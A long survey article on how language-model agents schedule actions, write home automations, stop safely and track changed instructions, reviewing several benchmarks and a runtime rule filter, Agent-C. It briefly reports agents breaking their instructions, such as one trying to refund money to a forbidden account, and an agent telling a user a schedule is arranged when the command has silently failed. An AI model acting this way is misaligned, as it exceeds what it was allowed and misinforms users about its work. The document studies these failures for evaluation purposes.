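Many digital tasks have no state equivalent to a motor at rest. Suppose an agent is renaming 400 files and updating the documents that link to them. If it stops after 200 files, some links may be broken, and neither continuing nor staying stopped is clearly safe. A category 1 stop helps if the agent can finish the current file and its links first, but someone has to plan where it can stop in advance. Otherwise the user must think about the consequences before pressing stop, which is what ISO wanted to avoid.

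A PLC also works with conditions that a sensor can detect, such as whether a tank is full. But a person might tell an agent to keep the house quiet until the baby has settled, which a switch can't detect. A model can listen and judge, but it can decide that the baby has settled too soon or fail to notice when it has. There is no standard way to test that judgement as there is for an emergency stop, which can be pressed to see if the machine stops.

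### When language models write the programs

Language models can now write PLC programs, and these programs give some evidence of how well the models handle starting, waiting and stopping. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in simulated plants, such as picking up a product or moving parts between stations that share equipment. Each model wrote three programs per task, with one attempt at each and no tools or feedback.

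The simulator ran every program under several conditions, with different starting positions, device speeds and requests, which gave 1,419 cases per model. After each scan, it calculated how the machinery and parts had moved and sent new sensor readings to the program. Easy tasks involve a single function, while hard ones involve separate jobs that share equipment or space.

| Model | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Went wrong after passing the basic check |
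|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 25% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 19% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 3% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 1% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 0% | 88% |

The last column shows how often a program that passed a basic check failed its task, broke a safety rule, or both. That check covered only the program's form and its inputs and outputs. A stricter check left much the same problem, as 40% of cases still went wrong in one set of programs that an industrial compiler had accepted.

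Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gripper that has to hold a part before a lift rises. The program tells the gripper to close, waits a fixed time, and raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, even within its normal range, the lift leaves the part behind. The program treats the command to close as proof that the gripper has closed, as an agent does if it reports "the heater is on" without reading the thermometer.

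Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs completed the task in 758 cases, but in 71 of those they broke a safety rule along the way. A test that checked only the final position of the part would have passed all 758.

When Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed for completion, no model's success rate rose by more than 1.4 percentage points, so most of the failed programs weren't just slow. Some were probably stuck waiting for something that could not happen. In one case, a gripper had to release a part onto a receiver, but the program waited to release it until a sensor detected that the receiver had the part.

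This program came from Agents4PLC, a method in which GPT-5.5 also writes the formal properties that a tool checks the program against. The program passed because the properties contained the same misunderstanding of the sensor as the program. An agent that writes both a household rule and its test could make the same mistake in both.

The checks were still of some use. Agents4PLC fully verified its programs for 11 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. All three failures came from the gripper program. These tasks may have been easier, though, and the checks ran out of time on 69 others. None of the four methods that added checking and repair consistently beat asking GPT-5.5 directly.

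The scoring seems sound. Kim and colleagues' reference programs passed all 473 combinations of task and condition, and the scoring rules rejected all 542 programs that the team had written to fail. But nobody has compared the simulated plants with physical ones. The hard tasks also have far more inputs and outputs, so coordination between jobs may not explain the whole drop. Newer models, or the same models with access to the simulator while they work, would probably do better.

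### Proving that a rule holds

A proof can cover every sequence of inputs, including those no one thought to simulate. Dantas and colleagues built a tool that turns a PLC diagram into a loop and lets the inputs take any value on each scan. It then looks for a sequence that breaks a stated rule, or tries to prove that none exists.

The team tested it on 241 programs. It proved 127 safe and found a violation in 90, and all of these results matched the expected answers. It rejected 17 because they used features it doesn't support, and the other seven passed only by relying on arithmetic that could overflow. The team wrote 217 of the programs, so the test shows little about large industrial ones. A separate checking tool gave the same result on all 207 programs it could run.

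One of the programs runs a motor forwards or backwards. The motor must never receive both commands at once, because that would cause a short circuit. The test suite had listed this program as faulty, but the tool proved it safe. The PLC works out the forward command first and uses the result to work out the backward command, so the order of the lines protects the motor. The original wiring diagram does not show this protection.

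The tool can also prove deadlines. For a single timer set to as much as 20 seconds, with scans of 10 to 30 milliseconds, it proved exactly how late the output could change in under 0.2 seconds of computation, using some added facts about how timers behave. For two timers in a row, it could search only a limited number of scans. The proofs depend on the scans keeping to their stated length. In one test, a single 40-millisecond scan in a program meant to scan every 10 milliseconds raised a proved limit of 50 milliseconds to 80.

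The tool can't prove rules that depend on a longer history, because its method works only if no single scan can break the rule from any starting state. Suppose two counters count the same pulses, so they always reach their limit together, and the rule requires this. The tool also considers starting states in which the counts already differ, and from there one pulse can break the rule, so the proof fails. A checker that works out which states the program can reach proves the same program safe in seconds.

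Many household rules are small enough for this kind of check, so a harness could try to prove that an agent's new rule never runs the heater and the air conditioning together. The user or the agent still has to state the right property. For the stairwell light, an engineer might require that the light is on only if the sensor detects motion or someone has switched it on. The tool would then report a violation one scan after the motion ends, even though the program is correct, because the property omits the 20 seconds that the light is supposed to stay on.

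### Enforcing rules from outside the model

A harness can also check each action as the agent takes it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that does this for rules about order, such as "confirm who the customer is before showing an order". Agent-C keeps a list of every tool call so far. When the model proposes another, a logic solver checks whether the list would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If it wouldn't, Agent-C blocks the call and has the model try again.

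Agent-C was tested on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. The agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused.

| Model | Followed the rules, alone | With Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, alone | With Agent-C |
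|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% scores follow from the design, since the filter blocks any call that breaks a rule. A filter that blocked every call would also score 100%, so the completion figures are more informative. The agents completed slightly more tasks with the filter than without it. Both models are now old, and newer ones may break fewer rules without the filter.

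Agent-C also accepts rules about what must come later, such as closing a file after opening it. The model breaks such a rule by leaving out a call, so Agent-C can't enforce it by blocking one. Instead, when the model tries to finish, the solver checks whether any required calls are still missing. If so, Agent-C ends the session with an error, and the file stays open unless something else closes it.

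This matters for temporary changes, which usually end long after the session does. A rule that the agent must turn the heater off after turning it on would fail when the agent finishes its reply, or push the agent to turn the heater off immediately. A better rule would require the agent to schedule the switch-off before it finishes. Agent-C could check for the scheduling call, and the harness or the heater's own timer would later turn the heater off.

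## How well models schedule actions and write home automations

A logic filter can require an agent to schedule a switch-off, but the agent must still choose the right command and time. Two benchmarks set in simulated homes test this. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models requests to schedule commands for later, among other tasks. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can write lasting rules. Earlier work such as *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's device commands with a reference list and included no scheduling.

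### Scheduling in a sped-up home

SimuHome has 600 episodes, each with one request in one simulated home. The simulator moves in steps of a tenth of a second and updates each room's temperature, humidity, light and air quality as devices run. It can run much faster than real time, so a job set for this evening finishes almost at once. Half of the requests can't be met, for example because the device doesn't exist or the times contradict each other, and the agent has to notice this and explain it.

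There are three kinds of scheduling request. Time-based requests give a time, as in "Turn off the lights and the humidifier in ten minutes". Event-driven requests depend on a machine finishing its cycle. Coordinated requests involve timing two or more machines together, such as having the dishwasher and the washer finish at the same time. The results below show how three of the stronger models did on feasible requests.

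| Model | Explicit control | Time-based | Event-driven | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 60% | 72% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 44% | 60% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 50% | 46% | 34% |

Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, so chance could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 12 points higher on event-driven requests than on time-based ones, but it probably doesn't explain the model's drop from 86% to 60%. The length of the requests may explain part of that drop. One request is for a bathroom fan to start in 9 minutes and speed up 7 minutes later, and for a light to come on in 28 minutes and brighten 17 minutes after that. An agent that got each of those four steps right 88% of the time would get all four right only 60% of the time.

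GPT-5.1 caught all 50 of the time-based requests with contradictory or mistaken times. But it took about two minutes on average to process a feasible scheduling request, which is too slow for a request like turning off a light in one minute.

### Errors that never reach the agent

An agent that controls a device directly often makes an invalid call first, then reads the error message and corrects itself. This happened in over 40% of the successful explicit-control episodes that Seo and colleagues analysed.

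The scheduler takes a start time and a list of commands and confirms that it has stored them. It doesn't check whether the commands will work, and if one fails at the scheduled time, the agent receives no error. For example, an agent that tries to set an air conditioner's fan speed immediately, without first turning the air conditioner on, sees the error and fixes it. If it schedules the same command for six o'clock, it gets a confirmation and tells the user that everything is arranged, but the air conditioner stays off.

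For simple requests, choosing the right devices, commands and steps seems to matter more than arithmetic. Of GPT-4.1's 25 failures on feasible time-based requests, 13 came from a wrong device, a wrong command or a missing step, and 2 came from miscalculated times. Miscalculation was more common on coordinated requests, where it caused 13 of 33 failures.

Seo and colleagues then tried two ways of helping GPT-4.1 recover. In the first, the simulator woke the agent every five minutes until the scheduled time, and again just after the commands ran. The agent could inspect the home, cancel its job and write a new one, but nobody told it whether anything was wrong. In the second, a simulated user told the agent the device was not in the expected state, and the agent tried again.

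| Request | Failures | Recovered by checking its own work | Recovered after hearing of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 25 | 2 (8%) | 15 (60%) |
| Event-driven | 27 | 5 (18.5%) | 15 (55.6%) |
| Coordinated | 33 | 0 | 22 (66.7%) |

The agent could have read the device's state in either case, so access to information doesn't explain the difference. It may have compared the home with its own mistaken plan and found that they matched. Some of the recoveries in the last column may also be due more to the second attempt than to the message. If the agent recovers after the scheduled time, the action still happens late.

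Seo and colleagues call the second setup unrealistic because it needs an observer who knows what the home should look like. Catching a misunderstood request does require such an observer, but a harness can detect a failed command without one. It can save any error the device returns, read the setting back at six o'clock, compare it with the setting the agent asked for, and wake the agent if they differ. This would catch the air conditioner that never came on, but not a light that came on at the wrong time because the agent added up the minutes wrongly.

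They suggest that the agent instead run its plan in a fast simulation of the home, see what goes wrong, and revise the plan before committing to it. This could catch missing steps and clashes between jobs hours in advance, if the simulation matches the real home. However, the simulation can't predict what people will do in the meantime.

### When the dishwasher finishes

"When the dishwasher finishes, turn off the kitchen lights" names an event as the trigger. In SimuHome, the agent instead reads how many minutes the dishwasher has left, calculates when it should finish, and schedules the lights to turn off at that clock time. It has to do this because the scheduler accepts only an absolute start time, no other tool waits for an event, and the agent's instructions tell it to use the machine's countdown to predict the end.

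The estimate is right as long as nobody touches the dishwasher. It would be wrong if, for example, someone made the request at 7:00, with 40 minutes left, and at 7:15 somebody paused the cycle to add a pan and forgot to restart it for 20 minutes. The table also includes a third method, in which the harness reads the countdown again before acting.

| Time | Dishwasher | Lights scheduled for 7:40 | Lights triggered by the finish | Countdown read again at 7:40 |
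|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 40 minutes left | On | On | On |
| 7:15 | Paused, 25 minutes left | On | On | On |
| 7:35 | Restarted, 25 minutes left | On | On | On |
| 7:40 | 20 minutes left | Go off | On | On, and the job moves to 8:00 |
| 8:00 | Finishes | Already off | Go off | Go off |

The scheduled lights go off 20 minutes early, perhaps while someone is still clearing up. The effect would be worse for other requests. In one episode, the user asks for an air purifier and a heat pump to come on 20 minutes after the washer finishes. With the same pause, they would come on just as it finished.

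Rereading the countdown works even if the machine is still paused, because the harness can keep rescheduling the job until the countdown reaches zero. It must reschedule the job rather than skip it. If "the dishwasher has finished" were an ordinary guard condition, the harness would check it at 7:40, find it false, and skip the job, leaving the lights on all night.

A direct event trigger is simpler if the device reports when it has finished, but it still requires deciding what counts as finished. If someone cancels the dishwasher's cycle at 7:15 and it reports only "stopped", the event trigger would turn the lights off immediately, while the clock-based job would turn them off at 7:40, after the dishwasher had been idle for 25 minutes.

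GPT-5.1 had no event trigger to choose, so its 72% on event-driven requests measures only how well it can read a countdown, add minutes and write valid commands.

### Writing a rule that stays

Models can write such triggers in *SMH-Bench*, which has 1,100 tasks in seven categories. The 150 tasks that require an automation specify a time, a state such as a temperature, or both. The homes range from small flats to one with 31 rooms and 135 devices.

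A rule in this benchmark has a list of actions and up to two conditions, one for time and one for the state of the home. The evaluator checks the trigger and the actions separately. It compares the model's schedule with the reference schedule, and checks that the model's state condition is true for the same device states as the reference condition, so the two can be worded differently. It then compares the effect of the actions with the target state, and fails the model if any unrelated device has changed.

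The 13 models worked in two ways. In the single-pass setting, a model read a full description of the home and wrote its answer as structured data. In the interactive setting, it started with only a list of rooms and devices and used tools to look up details, control devices and create rules.

| Model | Simple control, interacting | Automation, interacting | Simple control, one pass | Automation, one pass |
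|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 64.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 68.7% | 90.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 49.3% | 91.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.0% | 69.3% | 92.7% | 60.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average over all seven categories, and automation was its weakest category in both settings. The paper's scores don't quite support its description of automation as the most severe bottleneck across all models. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 64.0% on automation when interacting but only 52.8% on commands that involve several devices. Larger homes made automation harder. Gemini's one-pass automation score fell from 77.3% in the small homes to 56.7% in the largest, although only 30 automation tasks used that home.

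The rule format doesn't specify whether a rule is edge-triggered or level-triggered. In one request, the foyer fan-light should turn off and the living-room screen's volume should change to 30 once nobody has moved in the kitchen for fifteen minutes. The reference condition, that the time without movement exceeds 900 seconds, becomes true once and stays true until somebody walks into the kitchen. An edge-triggered rule would set the volume once, but a level-triggered rule would set it back to 30 at every check, so a person watching a film in the living room couldn't turn it up for long. Both rules have the same condition, so a model can pass without settling which is meant.

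### Wrong conditions and missing rules

An appendix to *SMH-Bench* sorts the errors of four models, separating automations with no condition from those whose condition the evaluator rejected. The number of failed tasks in this table is derived from the scores.

| Model and setting | Failed automation tasks | No condition | Condition rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, interacting | 54 | 13 | 18 |
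| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one pass | 44 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, interacting | 47 | 6 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one pass | 47 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, interacting | 76 | 44 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, one pass | 52 | 26 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, interacting | 54 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, one pass | 72 | 20 | 7 |

Only the last column can contain wrong triggers, and it may overstate them because it also includes conditions that the evaluator failed to validate. The count was at most 7 in 150 tasks in one pass and higher when the models interacted, possibly because they then had to find the right sensor and its exact properties themselves. The benchmark's requests also state their conditions fairly clearly, so a low count of wrong triggers is weak evidence of how a model would handle a vaguer request such as "notify me when it's above 20".

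A missing condition can mean that the agent never made the rule, not just that it formatted the rule badly. In one case, a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected someone. The agent understood the request and checked the sensors, but found that some areas might not have one, so it asked the user to confirm and stopped. Many people would find that question reasonable, but the evaluator counted a failure because there was no rule.

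Malformed output is a separate problem that affects every category. When interacting, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 65 errors in which a tool call lacked a required value or contained an empty one. In one error of this kind, an agent chose the right water heater and command but left out the quantity and temperature of the water, so the simulator rejected the call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 58 failed requests or unreadable answers in one pass. Malformed outputs are easier to fix than a wrong trigger because software can detect them before anything happens in the home.

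The two error columns account for only some of the failed automations. For Gemini in one pass, they cover at most 16 of 44. In the others, the model presumably gave wrong actions, left actions out, or asked a question when the benchmark's correct answer was a rule, but the appendix doesn't break those errors down by category.

### An oven with no time given

Some requests in *SMH-Bench* leave out information the agent can't supply. For example, "Use the oven to heat up my lunch" doesn't say how long. The agent should ask, and when the user answers "five minutes", it should start the oven in reheating mode with a 300-second timer so that the oven stops by itself.

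Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3% on ambiguous requests in one pass and 91.3% when it could interact, a gain of 45 tasks out of 150. Twelve of the 13 models improved. In one pass, the model already had a full description of the home and could reply with a question, so being able to look around the home probably doesn't explain the gain. The improvement may come from working in steps, which lets the model check what is possible before deciding whether to ask. Some of it may also come from formatting. Sonnet's 58 failed or unreadable answers all came from the one-pass setting, where it had to produce structured data, while an interacting agent could end with an ordinary sentence.

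Sonnet also acted 46 times in one pass when it should have asked. With the oven, that means making up a cooking time. An agent could instead use a cautious default, such as two minutes, and offer to continue. A hungry user might prefer that to a question, but the benchmark would count it as an error.

### After the last check

SimuHome moves its clock to each target time and checks the devices then, but it checks nothing after the last target time. In the episode with the bathroom fan and light, the last check comes at 45 minutes, so how long the light stays on after that doesn't affect the score.

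The evaluation doesn't always check the devices before the scheduled time either. One coordinated episode tests when a dryer starts by checking that it is stopped at 99 minutes and running at 100. But the episode with the air purifier and the heat pump lists only the state at 79 minutes. As Seo and colleagues describe the check, an agent that looked up the devices, switched both on immediately and left them running would also pass.

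Checking the result too early can also make an agent look worse than it is. On requests that only hinted at what the user wanted, GPT-4.1 often told lights to fade up over two or three seconds. The simulator checked the lights immediately, while they were still too dim, and marked the attempt as a failure. When the simulator waited three seconds before checking, GPT-4.1's score on those requests rose from 44% to 62%.

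*SMH-Bench* scores a rule on its condition and the effect of its actions, without running it for a day. One request is to set a bathroom fan-light to its dimmest light and lowest fan speed at ten at night. Neither the request nor the reference turns it off, so a rule that leaves the fan running until someone intervenes counts as a full success. The rule format has no field for an end condition or for restoring the previous state. A time pattern can specify a single date, which is enough for a one-off job, but a rule that depends only on a state has no way to specify when it ends.

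An agent that never switched anything off could therefore pass many tasks in both benchmarks, though not those that explicitly ask for something to be switched off. Neither benchmark has a category for changes that the agent should recognise as temporary, which is where agents in the Implicit Intelligence study did badly. An agent that thought to add a second rule turning the bathroom fan off at midnight might even lose marks, because its output would no longer match the reference.

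### Other systems that write rules

In September 2026, Samsung's SmartThings, a home platform with hundreds of millions of registered users, began using a language model to write automations in a pet care assistant. *Description-Guided Intermediate Representations* (Jang, 2026) describes how it works. SmartThings stores automations in a deeply nested format that models often get wrong, so the model writes them in a simpler format, and ordinary software translates that into the platform's own.

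Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model than Claude Opus 5.5, was tested on 100 requests for routines, 22 of which it should have refused. It averaged 85% when it wrote the platform's format directly, 95% with a simpler format that Opus had designed from the platform's own structure, and 98% with one that Opus had designed from plain-English descriptions of routines. Small formatting errors can cause failures. In one case under the 95% method, the model wrote just "dry" for the air conditioner's mode instead of the required labelled value, and the translation failed.

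A routine had to match the expected one almost exactly, so wrong triggers counted as errors too. Much of the 15% failure rate evidently came from the format, since the same model made few errors of any kind with a better one. The results aren't comparable with those of *SMH-Bench*, because the homes and requests differ. A language model wrote the test requests, and similar ones may have appeared during development.

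One of Jang's examples turns off a light after ten minutes without motion, at most once a day. The daily limit fills the instruction's "repetition" field, which most requests leave empty. The limit may also surprise the household. If the routine turns the light off after the room empties at nine in the morning, and somebody turns it on in the evening and leaves at eleven, the light stays on all night, even though the routine has followed the request exactly. In the development data, the expected answer for a similar request named a dehumidifier as the motion sensor until a developer corrected it. A benchmark with such a mistake would penalise a model that answered correctly.

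The SmartThings model stops once it has written the routines. The user approves them, and the platform's existing software runs them, which avoids the expense of running a model all day to monitor the house.

Other systems handle a single part of the problem. *FARM* (Badalov and Yoon, 2026) chooses from 1,724 triggers and 1,287 actions on IFTTT, a service that connects apps and devices. It picked both correctly for 81% of clear requests and 62% of ambiguous ones. Choosing from a list can settle whether the trigger is an event, since a trigger called "New row added to spreadsheet" is almost certainly one, but it doesn't settle the details. For "Notify me when it's going to rain tomorrow", a system can choose the right weather trigger and still use the wrong town.

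Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SmartHomeSecure*, added errors in indentation, quotation marks and other formatting to 100 real Home Assistant files, then had four language models repair them. Three of the models detected every error and repaired 87% to 93% of the files. The test didn't cover rules that are valid but wrong, such as one that runs only when it is both before sunrise and after sunset.

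A rule's meaning can also depend on the software that runs it. In *SmartIntent*, a building-automation system (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a rule engine checks the building at intervals and carries out a rule's action if its condition is true. By the paper's definition, a condition based only on a state is therefore level-triggered. The same words that produce one message in Home Assistant could produce a message at every check in *SmartIntent*, so a model needs information about which engine will run the rule.

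Some everyday phrases don't name a usable trigger. One example is the title of *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), a paper on a chatbot that turns such sentences into working reminders. Leaving the house can't be the trigger, because the reminder would come too late. The rule needs an earlier sign, such as movement in the hall at the usual time, and the reminder will sometimes go off when the person is only fetching the post.

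The models tested in both main benchmarks are now old, and newer ones probably do better, but the later results don't measure scheduling separately. *HomeFlow* (2026), from the company behind *SMH-Bench*, reports about 85.8% for GPT-5.5 on a different set of home tasks, and 87.0% for a much smaller model that its researchers trained in a simulated home. That simulator ends an episode as soon as every goal condition is met, so neither model had to decide when to stop. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) reuses SimuHome's simulator, but for requests in which the agent must work out from images and sounds which device the user means.

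## Keeping, changing and cancelling standing instructions

Over two months, someone might suspend a standing instruction for a night, change a number in it and then cancel it, often in remarks that barely mention the original. The agent needs to identify which version is in force every time it acts.

### One instruction over two months

*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) presents StateIF, a method for training language models to track changes to instructions. It gives every instruction one of six states. An instruction is active while it is in force, superseded once a newer one replaces it, revoked when the user withdraws it, and expired when its scope ends. A conditional instruction is dormant while its condition is false. If a user asks for something the developer has ruled out, the user's instruction is given the state conflict, and the developer's stays active.

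Six actions move instructions between these states: adding, overriding, revoking, making an exception, setting a condition, and expiring. A seventh, reaffirming, changes nothing. The example below applies some of these actions to a heating instruction.

| Date | What happens | 18 °C | 20 °C | 17 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | "Keep the bedroom at 18 °C at night until the end of March." | Active | | |
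| 5 February | "Make it 20 tonight, I've got a cold." | Superseded | Active | |
| 6 February | The exception ends | Active | Expired | |
| 20 February | "Make it 17 from now on." | Superseded | Expired | Active |
| 10 March | "Stop heating the bedroom at night." | Superseded | Expired | Revoked |

The 18 °C instruction is superseded twice but takes effect again only once. StateIF distinguishes the two cases by recording which instruction replaced it and how long the replacement lasts. An agent that mistook the remark about the cold for a permanent change would heat the bedroom to 20 °C for the next two weeks.

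Without the cancellation on 10 March, the 17 °C instruction should probably lapse at the end of the month. But the user set that end date on 1 February, and "from now on" could mean that it no longer applies. The agent should probably change only the temperature, since the user mentioned nothing else, and say in its reply that the heating will still stop at the end of March. "Cancel that" would be harder to interpret on 21 February, because it could mean going back to 18 °C or not heating the room at all.

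Yang argues that revoking an instruction is different from giving it a very low priority, since a low-priority instruction still applies when no other instruction conflicts with it. If the agent merely moved the bedroom rule to the bottom of its list on 10 March, it would still heat the room every night that no other rule applied.

In StateIF, an instruction can apply for the current turn, the next few turns, the whole session, or as long as a condition holds. A household agent also needs instructions that are tied to dates and ones that outlast the session, so a harness using this scheme would have to add both.

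### Forgetting and relapsing

Yang calls it omission when an agent fails to follow an instruction that is in force, and residue when it keeps following one that isn't. A cold bedroom in February is an omission and a warm one on 15 March is residue. A test that checks only active instructions can't detect residue. Even a test that looks for residue will miss some cases, because an agent still obeying a lifted ban often looks the same as one with nothing to do. If a user withdraws "don't run the washing machine before eight" and the machine stays off the next morning, the agent may still be obeying the ban or there may be no washing to do. Pure bans made up 37.8% of the inactive instructions in Yang's data, and Yang left them out of the residue score.

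*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measured both errors in Llama 3.1 8B. It used 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns in which a user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as replying in capitals, with at most three in force at once. Programs checked every reply. The model followed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. It also kept following withdrawn or replaced rules on 11% of later turns, counting only rules that a reply would rarely satisfy by chance. That rate stayed roughly level as the conversations went on.

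An obvious remedy is to have the model write out the rules in force before each reply. This made everything worse.

| | Ordinary chat | Writing its own list first |
|---|---|---|
| Active rules followed | 79% | 59% |
| Withdrawn rules still followed | 11% | 16% |
| Conversations with no error | 28% | 9% |

The lists matched the true state of the rules on only 0.3% of turns. The model left rules out, invented others based on the topic of conversation, and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty.

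Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep the list correctly. On the kinds of rule it had trained on, it wrote exactly the right list on 92% of turns, including which rules had been withdrawn, but it now followed withdrawn rules on 26% of turns. So a model can correctly record that the user has cancelled a rule and still follow it. Varshney and Yadav reduced this problem by training the model further on pairs of its own replies, one that followed a withdrawn rule and one that didn't, to prefer the second. The rate at which it followed withdrawn rules fell to 4% on familiar kinds of rule. In a test that also included unfamiliar kinds, the rate fell to 9%, compared with 13% for the original model. The further training also lowered the model's score on a general test of instruction following by 6.5 points.

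StateIF also trains the model to list the current instructions before it answers. It rewards the model for a correct list and for a reply that follows the active instructions and ignores the lapsed ones. Yang trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters this way, and their scores on five public benchmarks rose by an average of 6.4, 10.3 and 12.7 points respectively.

StateIF training produced its clearest gains on *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. *SEQUOR* reports that models follow constraints less accurately as conversations lengthen. Resetting the constraints midway restores accuracy to its starting level, but it then falls faster. Over the first 30 turns, the share of turns on which the 32-billion-parameter model satisfied every constraint fell by 32.5 points before StateIF training and by 3 points after it. But the public benchmarks mostly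 score constraints that are in force, so these gains are better evidence about omission than about residue.

### Stronger models

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and larger models do much better on the simplest form of the test. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) told models to add several empty helper functions to a program, then withdrew one of the requests. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function 1.1% of the time after two requests and 40.3% of the time after eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never wrote it. For Qwen3-8B, the number of requests mattered more than the length of the conversation, since the errors began as soon as the request was withdrawn and didn't increase with later turns.

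Omission looks rare in short exchanges too. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) gave two current models a constraint, made an unrelated request, and then inspected the result. The models kept the constraint in all 15 trials that could be judged, and in all 8 further trials where the second request asked for restructuring. But the exchanges lasted only three turns, and with just 15 trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

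Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used a harder test and found more problems. In their test, a user reveals each of 414 tasks in tool use, coding, databases and arithmetic bit by bit. In one task, the user is buying four bags, suggests buying two instead, and then either accepts or rejects the change. In another version, the user only clarifies what they have already said. The table combines results from all four kinds of task for some of the models.

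| Model | No interruption | Clarification only | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.8% | 55.3% | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0% | 60.9% | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1% | 54.1% | 62.1% | 58.2% |
| Average of eight models | 55.4% | 51.0% | 49.9% | 47.4% |

On average, scores fell by 8.06 points after a rejected change and by 5.55 after an accepted one. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it were in effect, and many of the new errors did contain the rejected or replaced value. But scores also fell by 4.43 points after clarification that changed nothing, so only about 3.6 of the 8.06 points come from the rejected change rather than from the extra conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 even did better after a rejected change than after clarification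 that changed nothing.

These losses are small compared with the drop in performance when a user spreads a task over several messages. The same eight models averaged 91.7% when the user stated the whole task at once. This suggests that an agent with a long history should collect the instructions still in force into one clear statement before acting on them.

### Remembering to act later

A formatting rule applies to every reply, but "Text Maya when the parcel arrives" requires the agent to do other things for hours or days and then act without anyone asking again. Psychologists call this kind of remembering prospective memory. It can be event-based, as here, or time-based, as in "text Maya at nine".

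*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a board game that psychologists use to test prospective memory in people. The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses one of three everyday actions, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its 81 pending tasks is due. The menu of tasks also contains decoys. The clock, the email inbox and nine other sources of information stay hidden unless the agent asks to see them. During the week the user cancels, reschedules or alters eleven tasks.

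The score penalises missed tasks and wrong actions equally:

score = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

An agent that completes 60 of 80 tasks on time and takes 20 wrong actions scores 120/160, or 75%. An agent that took every action at every step would complete every task on time but still score badly, because most of its actions would be wrong.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in several set-ups. The table gives averages across the models, with wrong actions and checks of hidden information counted per simulated week.

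| Set-up | Score | Wrong actions | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 25 | 13 |
| Model keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 17 | 15 |
| Model may turn on reminders to check | 65.1% | 22 | 16 |
| Reminder every hour | 56.6% | 53 | 22 |
| Reminder every half hour | 57.8% | 61 | 25 |
| Coordinator with three helper agents | 45.2% | 34 | 208 |

The average score for all eight models was 65.1%, which the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as GPT-5.4's best score. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in the same set-up and 72.5% alone. Each combination ran once, on the same week, so chance could explain gaps of a few points.

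Models working alone checked the clock or any other hidden source only 13 times in 80 steps. No set-up caught more than 17% of the tasks cued by a hidden source other than the clock. More reminders made the agents check more often, but also act when nothing was due. The coordinator and its helpers checked constantly and did worst of all, so checking more often isn't enough. If a task depends on a parcel's delivery, it would be better for the harness to monitor the delivery status and wake the agent when it changes.

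The agents also struggled with changes of plan. Even in the best set-up, they completed only 47% of the tasks the user had altered.

### Acting once and then stopping

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Pro-Memory, a memory system that separates remembering a task from deciding that it is due. Each record holds the goal, any condition for acting on it, the messages that support it, and whether the task is one-time or recurring. When something relevant comes up, the model rereads those messages and decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. It can also conclude that somebody has already achieved the goal or that the user has withdrawn it.

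A one-off goal leaves the list as soon as the agent issues the action, while a recurring goal stays. When Bei and colleagues turned off this removal, false alarms rose in both models they tested. But if the text to Maya fails to send, nothing will prompt another try, because the goal is already gone. A harness could instead mark the goal as "sent, not confirmed", which would prevent a repeat while keeping a record to check.

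These are the results on PM-Bench, converted into counts for the simulated week.

| Model | Missed, no memory system | Missed, Pro-Memory | Wrong actions, no memory system | Wrong actions, Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 8 |
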